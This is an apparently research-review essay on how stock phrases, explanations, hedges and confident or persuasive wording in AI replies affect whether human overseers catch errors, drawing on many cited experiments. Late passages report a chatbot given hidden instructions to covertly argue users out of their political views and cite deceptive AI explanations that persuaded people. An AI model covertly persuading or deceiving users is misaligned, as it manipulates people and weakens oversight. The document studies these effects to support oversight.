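General warnings made no significant difference. Warning people about what makes a statement easy to read seems to work better. In the later rhyme study, the advantage of rhyming sayings shrank when McGlone and Tofighbakhsh cautioned people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its meaning. This fits the fluency account, in which people misjudge a statement because they don't know why it felt easy, so being told that some statements are false doesn't help them work out which feelings to distrust.

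People can also learn to treat ease of reading as a sign of falsehood. *Truth is in the mind, but beauty is in the eye* (Vogel, Silva and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment by Unkelbach in which participants first practised on statements where high contrast went with falsehood and low contrast with truth. Afterwards they judged repeated statements less likely to be true than new ones, the reverse of the usual result. But when Silva and others varied contrast and repetition together, participants distrusted only high contrast and still took repetition as a sign of truth. An overseer who had caught several errors in polished replies might therefore become wary of polish but still trust replies that were easy to process for other reasons.

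Ye and colleagues cite evidence that the effect persists even when people have the relevant knowledge, and even when researchers pay them to be accurate. In one experiment, some people who knew that the short plaid skirt worn by Scots is called a kilt still found the statement that it is a sari more believable after reading it more than once.

### Does harder text make people think harder?

If people are more likely to believe text that is easy to read, they might think more carefully about text that is hard to read. Alter and colleagues argued in 2007 that difficulty acts as an alarm that prompts this more careful reasoning. In their best-known experiment, 40 people answered three maths problems with tempting wrong answers. In a typical problem of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but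 it costs 5 cents. People who read the problems in a hard-to-read font solved more of them.

The result did not replicate. In *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems*, Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015) pooled the original experiment with 16 replication attempts, covering more than 7,000 people. On average, people solved 1.43 out of 3 problems in an easy font and 1.42 in a hard one. Meyer and colleagues also found no benefit from hard fonts among people of different ability or in different settings. Hard fonts slowed people down slightly, but there was little sign that they used the extra time to reason. Several studies have also failed to replicate a related finding that students learn more from material in a difficult font.

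Solving a puzzle and checking someone else's answer are different tasks, but both require a person to doubt an answer that looks right. Based on these results, designers have no reason to expect ugly or awkward text to make overseers more careful. Even if hard-to-read text did lower belief, it would presumably lead overseers to reject more correct outputs as well as more wrong ones. Interfaces where overseers give their own answer first are a different kind of remedy, because they directly require thought.

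### Does the ease spread to the next claim?

In almost all of these experiments, the easy text was the claim itself. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh mention one that used familiar wording, in which students judged "Opposites attract" to be more accurate than an unfamiliar sentence that made the same claim. This may be because the familiar sentence was easier to read. The American Scholar's *If It Talks Like the Truth* suggests another explanation, that people assume a saying must have lasted for a reason. Neither explanation applies well to "let me walk through this step by step", which contains no claim itself and introduces a new one. No experiment seems to have tested whether people believe the same claim more when the stock phrase beside it is more familiar.

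The nearest evidence comes from studies of photographs. Newman, Garry and Unkelbach (2015) report that people who judge claims quickly are more likely to believe one that appears with a related photo, even though the photo proves nothing. Newman and others had earlier reported a similar effect for words that gave no evidence. In *The photo-truthiness effect*, King-Nyberg (2025) describes the proposed explanation, which is that the photo brings related ideas to mind and makes the claim easier to process. But a photo of a giraffe helps people picture a claim about giraffes, while a stock phrase fits any claim and doesn't help people picture it. This difference also limits how far stock phrases can be compared with familiar topics, which Ozubko and Fugelsang (2011) discuss when they cite a finding that people endorsed more claims about familiar topics than about unfamiliar ones.

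Vogel and colleagues give a reason to doubt that an easily read phrase makes the text around it seem truer. They showed 264 people trivia statements in high or low contrast, some new and some paraphrasing statements they had already read. On a six-point truth scale, paraphrases averaged 4.52 and new statements 4.09, while contrast made a difference of only 0.10. Among people who instead rated how pretty the statements looked, contrast changed ratings by a full point and repetition had no significant effect. A second experiment, in which people learned which judgment to make only after the statement had disappeared, gave a similar pattern. People apparently rely on the kind of ease that seems relevant to the question, and for truth that is mainly how easily they understand the statement. A stock phrase is easy to understand, but it doesn't make the next sentence easier to understand, so it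 may not make that sentence seem truer. This is an inference, because Vogel and colleagues did not test ease that came from neighbouring text.

Transfer looks even less likely under the main rival to the fluency account, the referential theory. According to this theory, which Ye and colleagues describe, repetition strengthens the links between ideas in memory, such as Osorno and Chile, and people believe statements whose parts fit together. A later statement that connects the same ideas in an inconsistent way does not become more believable. *Judging fast and slow* supports this theory with evidence that time pressure does not increase the repetition effect. It should increase the effect if people relied on ease when hurried and on knowledge when unhurried. If the theory is right, the familiarity of "Great question" cannot make a 20% rise in sales more believable, because the phrase creates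 no link between 40, 50 and 20%.

An experimenter could adapt the rhyme study to test whether the ease of reading a stock phrase spreads to the claim that follows it. Some overseers would see a claim after "Let me walk through this step by step", others would see it after an unusual phrase of the same length and meaning, such as "Allow me to go along this stage by stage", and a third group would see it with no phrase before it. If overseers read the claim faster and accepted it more often after the familiar phrase, whether or not the claim was correct, that would be good evidence that ease spreads. If both phrases raised acceptance equally, the cause would have to be something other than familiarity, such as the promise of a step-by-step explanation.

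The fluency account applies much more directly to the claim than to the stock phrases around it. The incorrect statement "Unit sales rose from 40 to 50, a 20% increase" is short and easy to read on its own. If that ease leads overseers to accept the figure, deleting "Great question" will not help them catch the error.

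## Does the look of a reason stop people from checking it?

A hurried reader might also mistake a phrase such as "Let me walk through this step by step" for the explanation that should follow it. Psychologists have studied a version of this mistake since the 1970s, when an experiment at a photocopier suggested that people will accept a reason that gives no information.

### The empty "because"

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) reports an experiment on 120 people who were about to use a copying machine at the City University of New York. An experimenter with either 5 or 20 pages to copy asked each person to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush", or an empty one, "because I have to make copies". The empty reason adds no information, since everyone at a copier has to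 make copies. Langer and her co-authors called it "placebic", the origin of the term "placebic explanation". They counted the favour as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if the experimenter had more.

| Share who agreed | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

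The empty reason worked as well as the real one when the favour was small, but made no difference when it was large. Ellen Langer and colleagues concluded that people often follow a script in which any reason is enough to grant a favour, and pay attention to the reason itself only when the favour takes some effort.

Popular accounts tend to report the first row of the table and leave out the second. The statistician Andrew Gelman (2024), in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness*, criticises a business book that calls "because" a magic word. With both sizes of favour combined, 37.5% of people agreed when given no reason, 50% when given the empty reason and 62.5% when given the real one. The 12.5-point difference between no reason and the empty reason has a standard error of about 11 points, so it could easily be due to chance. For small favours the difference is 33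 points, with a standard error of 14, but that amounts to only five people. The published test compared no reason with the two kinds of reason together. If we compare no reason with the empty reason alone, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

Later evidence was less favourable. In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported three more studies at copying machines. In the first, with 82 people, fewer agreed when the experimenter said "because I don't want to wait" than when he or she claimed to feel really sick. In the other two, with 42 and 96 people, reasons like not wanting to wait produced less compliance than the original requests, and neither study reproduced the 1978 result. If any reason were good enough, not wanting to wait should have worked too.

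Folkes changed some of the conditions and wording, so the study was only a partial replication. Langer and her co-authors replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous. Gelman looked for an exact replication and found none.

The copier experiment is therefore more useful as a source of hypotheses than as evidence, and one of those hypotheses bears on oversight. A person who granted a large favour had to stand and wait, which may have made them listen. An overseer who accepts a wrong output usually suffers no immediate inconvenience, because the effort lies in checking and objecting. On Langer's account, accepting the output resembles granting the small favour, even when the error has serious consequences later. The comparison is limited, though, because people can let a stranger go first out of courtesy without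 believing anything the stranger said.

### Placebic explanations from machines

Computer scientists took up the idea when they began to build systems that explain their decisions. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested a prototype food recommender on 30 people, divided into groups that saw no explanation, a placebic one or a real one. They found that placebic explanations may produce levels of trust similar to those from real ones. With so few people in each group, they could easily have missed a real difference between the two kinds. They also measured trust, which is not the same as accepting a wrong recommendation.

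In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) measured what people learned in a larger experiment. They asked 189 people to decide at what age someone should start claiming US Social Security payments. Participants practised on ten cases. After each one they saw the best age, and two of the three groups also saw an explanation from an AI agent. For a person who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that "filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run". The useful explanation was that people with long lifespans should file later, because waiting increases the monthly payment. Everyone then decided ten more cases without help.

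People who read useful explanations missed the best age by 2.52 years on average, compared with 3.05 for those who read placebic ones and 2.87 for those who read none. The groups with useful and placebic explanations were equally satisfied with the agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Shymanski and colleagues had predicted that people who read placebic explanations would be more satisfied with the practice session than people who read nothing, but they were not. Because the agent never gave a wrong answer, the experiment cannot show whether placebic explanations make people miss errors.

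Other results conflict. Shymanski and colleagues cite one study in which placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI classifier, and another in which they increased trust only when people thought a human had made the decision. In Spillner, Ringe and colleagues' *My, my, how can I resist you?*, people judged whether a song had won the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the AI when it gave a bogus explanation than when it gave none. *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (Nourani, Kabir and colleagues, 2019) reports that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. A bad explanation can apparently count against a system if people notice that it is bad.

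The experiment that best separates the effect of having an explanation from the effect of what it says used language models rather than people as judges. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 estimated the size of the error in forecasts of household electricity use. Some forecasts came with their own written explanation, some with an explanation of a different forecast, and some with none. The judges' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 with no explanation, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with the mismatched one, although the increase with the mismatched one just missed statistical significance. Neither kind of explanation made the judges more accurate.

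In another test, Lukassen and colleagues distorted the data behind the forecasts. The judges recognised 30% of the resulting forecasts as unreliable without an explanation and only 15% with one, because the explanations described the distorted data as if it made sense. Human readers might do better or worse than the judges, but explanations seem to make them more confident too. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) reports that explanations consistently made human analysts more confident without improving their performance.

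### When a wrong answer comes with an explanation

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how often people accept wrong answers from an AI. They gave 308 people eight factual questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Every question came with an answer from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers were a single sentence, while others came with a paragraph of explanation, three links to sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations for both right and wrong answers.

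In the table, "accepted" means the participant's final answer matched Theta's. The last two rows show discrimination (d′) and the decision criterion (c), calculated from the rates that Kim and colleagues report.

| | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 78.2% | 82.8% | 68.2% | 76.9% |
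| Wanted to ask a follow-up, right answer | 71.4% | 28.2% | 34.4% | 12.7% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up, wrong answer | 65.3% | 27.6% | 47.1% | 25.6% |
| Discrimination, d′ | −0.33 | −0.17 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Criterion, c | −0.61 | −0.86 | −0.55 | −0.79 |

Explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by almost 5. Most of the change was in the criterion, as if people had become more willing to accept whatever Theta told them. Sources instead improved discrimination, raising acceptance of right answers and lowering acceptance of wrong ones. The values of d′ are negative because Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study could answer correctly, so the wrong answer often looked more plausible than the right one. Explanations might do less harm on questions where people have better intuitions.

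The effect on follow-up questions was much larger. Participants could write a question for Theta or state that they were satisfied, and an explanation cut the share who wrote one about a wrong answer from 65% to 28%. Asking for support is a form of pushback, so this is the most direct evidence here that explanations reduce it. Some of the drop is harmless, because people given a one-sentence answer may ask why, and an explanation already tells them. But a good explanation should leave people with more questions when the answer is wrong than when it is right, and these explanations did not. With sources alone, participants asked noticeably more about wrong answers than about right ones. Participants also rated the justification for wrong answers as highly as for right ones (5.51 and 5.52 out of 7).

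It is less clear how much the unasked questions matter. Before the main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with the help of ChatGPT. When participants tried follow-up prompts, they changed their final answer in only 3 of 47 cases. Checking sources seems to have been more useful. Participants reached the right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in 7 of those cases they had checked a source.

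In the main experiment, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, those who opened one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't open any, though more careful people may have been more likely to click. The links led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources that chatbots provide.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People still accepted 69.7% of wrong answers with a contradictory explanation, compared with 83.3% of those with a consistent one. So participants responded to an explanation's content as well as to its presence. But Kim and colleagues did not plant the contradictions, so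 the three questions may have differed from the others in other ways.

We can't tell from this experiment what made the explanations persuasive. They were up to 180 words long and contained specific facts, which a reader with no other information could reasonably give some weight. Testing explanations with the same length and tone but no facts would have shown how much of the effect came from appearance.

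### Which flaws in reasoning do people miss?

Reasoning traces give overseers more to inspect than a short explanation does. *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025) studied whether people find the flaws in them. Each of 800 participants saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, a model's step-by-step reasoning about it, and a verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. In some versions, the researchers had altered sound reasoning by removing a necessary step, adding a contradiction or inventing a detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how far they agreed with the verdict and trusted the system.

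Participants reported an error in 69% of the chains with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound chains. Missing steps are hard to notice because there is no statement to object to, and some participants may have thought the missing step too obvious to state. Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined unaltered reasoning from six models.

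People who missed a flaw agreed with the verdict about as much as people who had read sound reasoning (4.08 and 4.21 out of 7), while people who caught one agreed less (3.30). Park and colleagues suggest that readers who like a conclusion examine the reasoning less. Their data also fit another explanation, that participants who liked the verdict were less willing to report any error but no worse at telling contradictory reasoning from sound reasoning. Participants reported 55% of contradictions when the verdict matched the accepted answer, which was usually the one they agreed with, and 82% when it did not. They also raised fewer false alarms about sound reasoning when the verdict matched (4% compared with 27%). If we count a reported contradiction as a hit, d′, which measures how well participants told the two kinds of reasoning apart, is 1.88 for matching verdicts and 1.53 for the others.

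### Same reasoning, different wording

In the same experiment, Park and colleagues varied how certain the reasoning sounded. They used boosters such as "definitely" and "it is evident that", or hedges such as "might" and "perhaps", and kept the argument and its length essentially unchanged. Participants reported errors in 50.4% of the hedged versions, 47.0% of the neutral ones and 40.5% of the confident ones. Agreement and trust hardly changed. This comes close to testing whether stock phrases discourage questioning, and it suggests that boosters can make people report fewer errors without making them agree more with the conclusion.

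It is unclear how much confident wording increases missed errors, because the averages for tone appear to include sound reasoning. Participants reported errors about 58% of the time across the three kinds of flawed chain and about 48% of the time across all four kinds, and the averages for tone are much closer to the second figure. Part of the drop in reported errors may therefore reflect fewer false alarms. However, Park and colleagues report that confident wording made the most difference where a step was missing.

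In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked 68 people to check six factual claims each with the help of a model that displayed its reasoning. The reasoning ended with an added sentence expressing confidence ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), one expressing doubt, or neither. People accepted the model's answer in 96% of cases after the confident sentence, 91% with no added sentence and 84% after the doubtful one. The added sentence was unrelated to whether the reasoning was sound, so for these participants it was only a stock phrase. Trust in the answer fell significantly after the doubtful sentence but did not rise significantly after the confident one.

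Flawed reasoning lowered acceptance from 94% to 86%. These figures don't measure overreliance, because a flawed rationale could come with a correct answer. In the published example, the rationale wrongly places Miami in California, but the answer, that Miami is not on the West Coast, is correct. Someone who accepted that answer was mistaken only about the argument for it.

Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared. One group saw it at once, another after a short delay, and a third only if they pressed a button to show the "thinking steps". Acceptance was 89%, 95% and 88%, respectively. People accepted about as many answers when they saw the reasoning at once as when they had to press a button to see it, and the differences between the three groups were not significant. However, with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect.

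### What this means for "here is why"

These experiments varied three things that are easy to confuse: whether a reason is present, how good it is, and whether it contains conventional wording that adds nothing to it.

| Study | Presence of a reason | Quality of the reason | Conventional wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellen Langer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Only "because", together with a reason |
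| Eiband and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Shymanski and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Yes | Only through unplanned contradictions | No |
| Lukassen and colleagues (models as judges) | Yes | Yes, by mismatching explanations | No |
| Park and colleagues | No | Yes | Boosters and hedges |
| Sun and colleagues | No | Yes | A sentence about certainty |

None of these studies tested a stock phrase like "Here is why". The strongest evidence, from Kim and colleagues, is about explanations with real content, and the findings on wording are about expressions of certainty. "Here is why" offers no facts and expresses no certainty, so neither result directly applies to it.

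The effect of a phrase like "Here is why" probably depends on what follows it. If a full explanation follows, readers can see that it is an explanation, and the phrase may add little to the effect it would have had anyway. The phrase can mislead more when it introduces a placebic explanation that merely restates the answer, as in "Here is why: sales rose 20% because the new figure is 20% higher than the old one." Readers who are skimming might accept this, but the Eurovision study suggests that those who notice that it is empty could become more suspicious than if they had seen no explanation.

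Signposts could also help people check reasoning. Participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they wanted reasoning in separate steps so they could see where it went wrong. A signpost that names the steps ("first the change in units, then the change divided by the original 40") might expose a missing step, the flaw that people in Park and colleagues' experiment were worst at finding. "Let me walk through this step by step" doesn't name any steps, so readers can't check the reasoning against it.

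Adding two conditions to Kim and colleagues' design would settle much of this question. One would put "Here is why" before the existing explanations, and the other before a restatement of the answer, with a control group that saw the restatement alone. If the phrase made people accept more wrong answers only when a restatement followed, they would be accepting the phrase in place of a reason. If it made no difference in either case, designers who want people to question answers more should leave such phrases alone and work on the explanations.

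## Does confident or persuasive wording make people accept more errors?

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) tested 320 people and did not find that they followed an AI system more often as its explanations became more persuasive. We would expect such an increase if forceful wording had an effect beyond that of having any explanation.

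### From a neutral explanation to propaganda

Half of the participants predicted whether high-school students would pass a class, and the other half predicted whether Americans earned more than $108,000 a year. For each of 20 cases, they saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. A quarter saw nothing else. The rest also saw an explanation that was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The researchers got the extreme version by asking the model for "a propaganda and logical fallacies style". The three kinds of explanation were similar in length and reading difficulty. After each case, participants learned whether they had been right.

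One case was a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week. The neutral explanation described her hours as less than full-time but noted that executives often receive bonuses and stock options. The extreme one began "Ladies and gentlemen" and presented her short week as a strategic choice.

People followed significantly more of the AI's predictions when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. The increase with persuasive explanations was not significant, and with extreme ones reliance seemed to taper off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that more persuasive explanations would make people follow the AI more often and decide less accurately.

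The only significant rise in reliance came when the neutral explanation was added to the bare prediction, which counts against a simple rule that more confident wording wins more acceptance. We can't conclude that persuasion backfires, because Marusich and colleagues do not report a significant drop from the neutral version to the extreme one. The extreme version also contained exaggeration and bad arguments, which gave people a good reason to distrust it, so it isn't a pure test of confidence. A single "clearly" might work better because it is less noticeable.

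In the published examples, the phrase "here's why" appears in three of the four persuasive explanations and in neither of the neutral ones. Reliance was no higher with the persuasive explanations than with the neutral ones, but this is weak evidence about the phrase because the versions also differed in many other ways.

The other findings come from exploratory analyses, which the researchers had not planned in advance. People who saw explanations followed more wrong predictions, and the increase was at least as large as for right ones. That helps explain why accuracy stayed flat. Suppose explanations make people accept 5 percentage points more of both kinds. If 70% of predictions are right, accuracy rises by 0.7 × 5 − 0.3 × 5, or 2 points, and that gain can disappear if acceptance of wrong predictions rises more.

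People also took longer to decide after reading extreme explanations, although decision times varied widely. Timing started only once the whole explanation had appeared, so the delay may reflect rereading, confusion or a closer look at the facts. If people did look more closely, it did not make them more accurate. About 30% of participants who saw a bare prediction or a neutral explanation did better than the AI, compared with about 23% of those who saw either persuasive version, but this difference was not significant.

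### What a hedge does when it carries no information

Propaganda changes many things at once, but some of the researchers behind the Theta experiment had earlier isolated a single phrase. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any sources they liked. One group worked without AI. A control group saw four right and four wrong answers from a fictional "AI system A", which the researchers had adapted from July 2023 replies by Microsoft's Copilot in Bing.

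Two more groups saw the same answers, but on half of them a hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No". One group saw first-person hedges ("I'm not sure, but it seems to me"), and the other saw impersonal ones ("It's unclear, but it seems like"). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge didn't indicate whether an answer was wrong. This is one of the few experiments to vary a stock phrase while keeping the rest of the content fixed, although a hedge should encourage pushback.

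The first-person hedges made people less likely to accept the system's answers. People who saw them agreed with 74.8% of the answers, compared with 80.9% in the control group, and their own accuracy was higher, at 72.8% compared with 63.9%. Both differences were significant. Participants without AI were about as accurate, at 74.2%, which is unsurprising because half of the AI's answers were wrong.

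The table gives estimates from an exploratory analysis of how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. It also gives discrimination (d′) and the decision criterion (c), calculated from those estimates.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 92.2% | 56.4% | 1.26 | −0.79 |
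| First-person group, hedged answers | 89.2% | 48.0% | 1.29 | −0.59 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 94.8% | 67.2% | 1.18 | −1.04 |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 83.1% | 52.0% | 0.91 | −0.50 |

Within each group, the hedge mainly made people more inclined to reject answers, whether right or wrong, as we would expect from a phrase that appeared at random. A first-person hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers by 8.4 percentage points and of right answers by 3.0 points. At those rates, it makes people's judgments more accurate only if more than about 26% of answers are wrong. For the impersonal hedge, the threshold is about 43%. If a system is wrong one time in five, adding hedges at random would therefore make overseers slightly less accurate, though it might still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

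Kim and colleagues conclude that first-person hedges work better, but the evidence for this is mixed. The two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Comparing hedged with unhedged answers within each group seems to favor impersonal hedges, which lowered agreement by a significant 13.8 points, while first-person hedges lowered it by 6.1 points, which was not significant.

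The hedges also led people to check answers more often. In the first-person group, participants reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Several wrote that the system's uncertainty had prompted them to search or to read the linked sources. A few guessed that the hedge was there to avoid liability.

People who saw the first-person hedges were also less inclined to use the system again, averaging 2.91 out of 5 on that measure compared with 3.25 in the control group. If ordinary users react the same way, this is one more reason training on approval might discourage useful hedges.

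### Stated certainty and length

*I'm Not Sure, But* compared hedged answers with unhedged ones. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied both the degree of certainty and the length of the explanation. They showed 179 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o to multiple-choice or trivia questions. Each answer was worded as not sure, somewhat sure or sure. Some answers contained only that wording ("I am not sure that the answer is [A]"), while others added a short or long explanation. Participants estimated the probability that the answer was right.

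Their estimates rose with each step in stated certainty for all three models. Their estimates were also higher for long explanations (typically 64 to 115 words) than for short ones (24 to 34 words), and higher for short ones than for the statement of certainty alone.

Longer explanations did not help people recognise errors. Steyvers and colleagues measured this with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a person rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the data were about four times more likely if length made no difference than if it did.

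These explanations differed in content as well as wording, since the longer ones contained more facts and the unsure ones sometimes gave reasons for doubt. But length may matter by itself. Steyvers and colleagues cite a peer review experiment by Goldberg and colleagues, in which readers found longer reviews more persuasive even though the content was the same. If the same is true of AI output, padding a reply with signposts and offers of help could make a figure in it more convincing, whether or not the figure is correct.

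People can use stated certainty well if it follows the model's actual chance of being right. Steyvers and his co-authors found that the models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with AUCs of about 0.75 to 0.78, but people who read ordinary explanations managed only 0.59 to 0.60. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's probability, with unsure wording for low probabilities and sure wording for high ones. In this subset, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates came closer to the models' true accuracy.

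In the medical experiment, random hedges mostly changed how readily people accepted answers overall, whereas wording matched to the model's probability helped them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. An overseer therefore gains much more from hedges on the claims the model is less sure of than from a generally cautious tone.

Even the matched wording didn't help people choose better answers to the multiple-choice questions, as few participants knew enough to improve on the model. Participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time. Overseers who can send a doubtful claim to an expert would presumably benefit more from matched wording.

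These were also ratings of confidence, and people's behavior may change less than their ratings. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), readers judged texts before and after the texts passed through a chain of AI systems. Hedged passages became more assertive along the way. Readers found the final versions more credible, trustworthy and convincing, but their reported intentions to act did not change to match.

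### Confidence that people supply themselves

Even plain wording may seem confident when it comes from a machine. In *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, Colombatto and Fleming (2026) describe an "illusion of confidence" in AI. In the first of their seven experiments, 113 people watched a robot and another person decide which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. The agents wrote nothing, and they performed equally well because their accuracy and response times came from the same underlying data. On a scale from 0 to 100, people rated how confident the robot seemed at 54 on average, and the person at 46.

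The difference also appeared when the agents compared the populations of countries, but was not significant when they identified emotions in faces. It seems to come largely from beliefs about how capable machines are. In the last experiment, people first watched two algorithms, one right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both were then right 65% of the time, but people still thought the one that had been more accurate before was more confident. In another experiment, participants who had already made a choice were more willing to change it on an algorithm's advice than on a person's.

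People also judged faster decisions to be more confident. This may matter for chatbots, which often answer far faster than a person could, but Colombatto and Fleming studied response times in simple choices, not written replies.

If overseers already assume that an AI system is sure of itself, a booster such as "clearly" adds little, while a hedge contradicts that assumption. In the study by Sun and colleagues, trust fell after a sentence expressing doubt but did not rise significantly after one expressing confidence, which fits this idea. It is still only a hypothesis, because Colombatto and Fleming did not vary wording. If it is correct, deleting "clearly" from a wrong answer would help less than adding a hedge where the evidence is weak.

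### Advice that helps and advice that people like

Confident delivery is harmless when the advice is right. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) compared eight styles of advice in a fact-checking task. Each of the 98 participants judged 40 claims, for example that the series *How I Met Your Mother* is set in Los Angeles. After a first guess, they could ask for advice and then change their answer.

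One style, which the researchers call Oracle, stated the decisive fact directly. In this example, the fact was that the characters live in Manhattan. Another style presented the evidence as a chain of steps. The rest included probing questions, tangential details, missing facts and absurdities, such as the remark that noble gases have a "noble and mild nature in society".

Average accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Direct advice and step-by-step advice were among the most helpful, although the paper is inconsistent about which helped most. Step-by-step advice raised accuracy by about 22 points. Probing questions did not improve accuracy, and people who received them took 18 seconds longer per claim than those given direct advice.

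Participants' preferences were a poor guide to which advice helped them. They ranked advice with tangential details first, describing it as quick and uncomplicated, but its 10-point gain in accuracy was not significant. Direct advice ranked in the middle. People also became more confident after every style of advice, including the styles that had not made them more accurate. A developer who asked users which style they preferred could therefore choose one that makes them more confident but not more accurate.

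The comparison between styles is much less reliable than it looks from these figures. Each claim appeared with only one style of advice, and each style had only five claims. If the five claims for step-by-step advice happened to be ones where evidence easily changes people's minds, that style would look better than it is. Also, 26 of the 40 claims were false, so someone who answered "false" every time would be right 65% of the time. A style that made people more suspicious could therefore raise accuracy without helping them tell true claims from false ones. Sabouri and colleagues suggest this may be why absurd advice worked about as well as direct advice.

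Some styles also left out or changed information, so the experiment did not test wording alone. Because the direct advice was always accurate, we can't tell how often people would have followed it if it had been wrong. For overseers, the most useful result is probably that short, direct advice can help when it contains the fact they need.

### Do style or facts do the persuading?

Research on political persuasion also suggests that content matters a great deal. Hackenburg and colleagues, quoted in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), found that long conversations dense with information shifted political attitudes the most, although length may account for part of this. Marusich and colleagues cite studies in which emotional messages persuaded people less than logical ones. If facts account for most of a message's persuasive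 effect, a wrong but detailed explanation may keep most of its influence even without the stock phrases.

Persuasive claims can be false, however. Marusich and colleagues cite a study by Danry and colleagues in which deceptive AI explanations could persuade people more than accurate ones. The misleading answers that Wen and colleagues studied also relied on invented quotations and selective evidence. An overseer who checks two of a reply's twelve specific claims and finds both correct may reasonably, but wrongly, trust the rest.

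Velez and colleagues studied how much of a chatbot's persuasive effect remains in everyday use. They built their own chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it. Everyone used the ordinary version for four weeks. One group then received a version with hidden instructions to argue against each person's view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. This version could raise the subject only in passing, where it fitted naturally, and at most once per conversation. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

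Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, which was not significant (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while a single open conversation moved it by 21. The researchers decided to express the results in percentage points after seeing the data. On the three-question scale they had planned to use, covert argument shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation by 0.36.

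Most of the gap is probably because the covert version had fewer opportunities to persuade people. Even after the researchers added a news story and suggested topics to encourage talk about economics, 40% of the people with the covert version never had a conversation that mentioned basic income. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the average effect on them would be about 0.034/0.6, or 0.06 standard deviations. That is still only a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, but these people had usually seen just a few passing remarks about basic income, while the open conversation was entirely about it.

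A smaller experiment on the same platform supports this explanation. As in the larger one, the chatbot had hidden instructions, here to present social media favourably, but this time the researchers paid everyone to discuss that topic. Participants' opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and some of the change remained three weeks later.

In the main experiment, the covert arguments against basic income often began by acknowledging its benefits, while those in favour usually made their case directly. The arguments in favour had a larger effect (0.057 standard deviations, compared with 0.022). The wording may have contributed, but the arguments in favour also appeared more often, so we can't attribute the difference to the opening concession.

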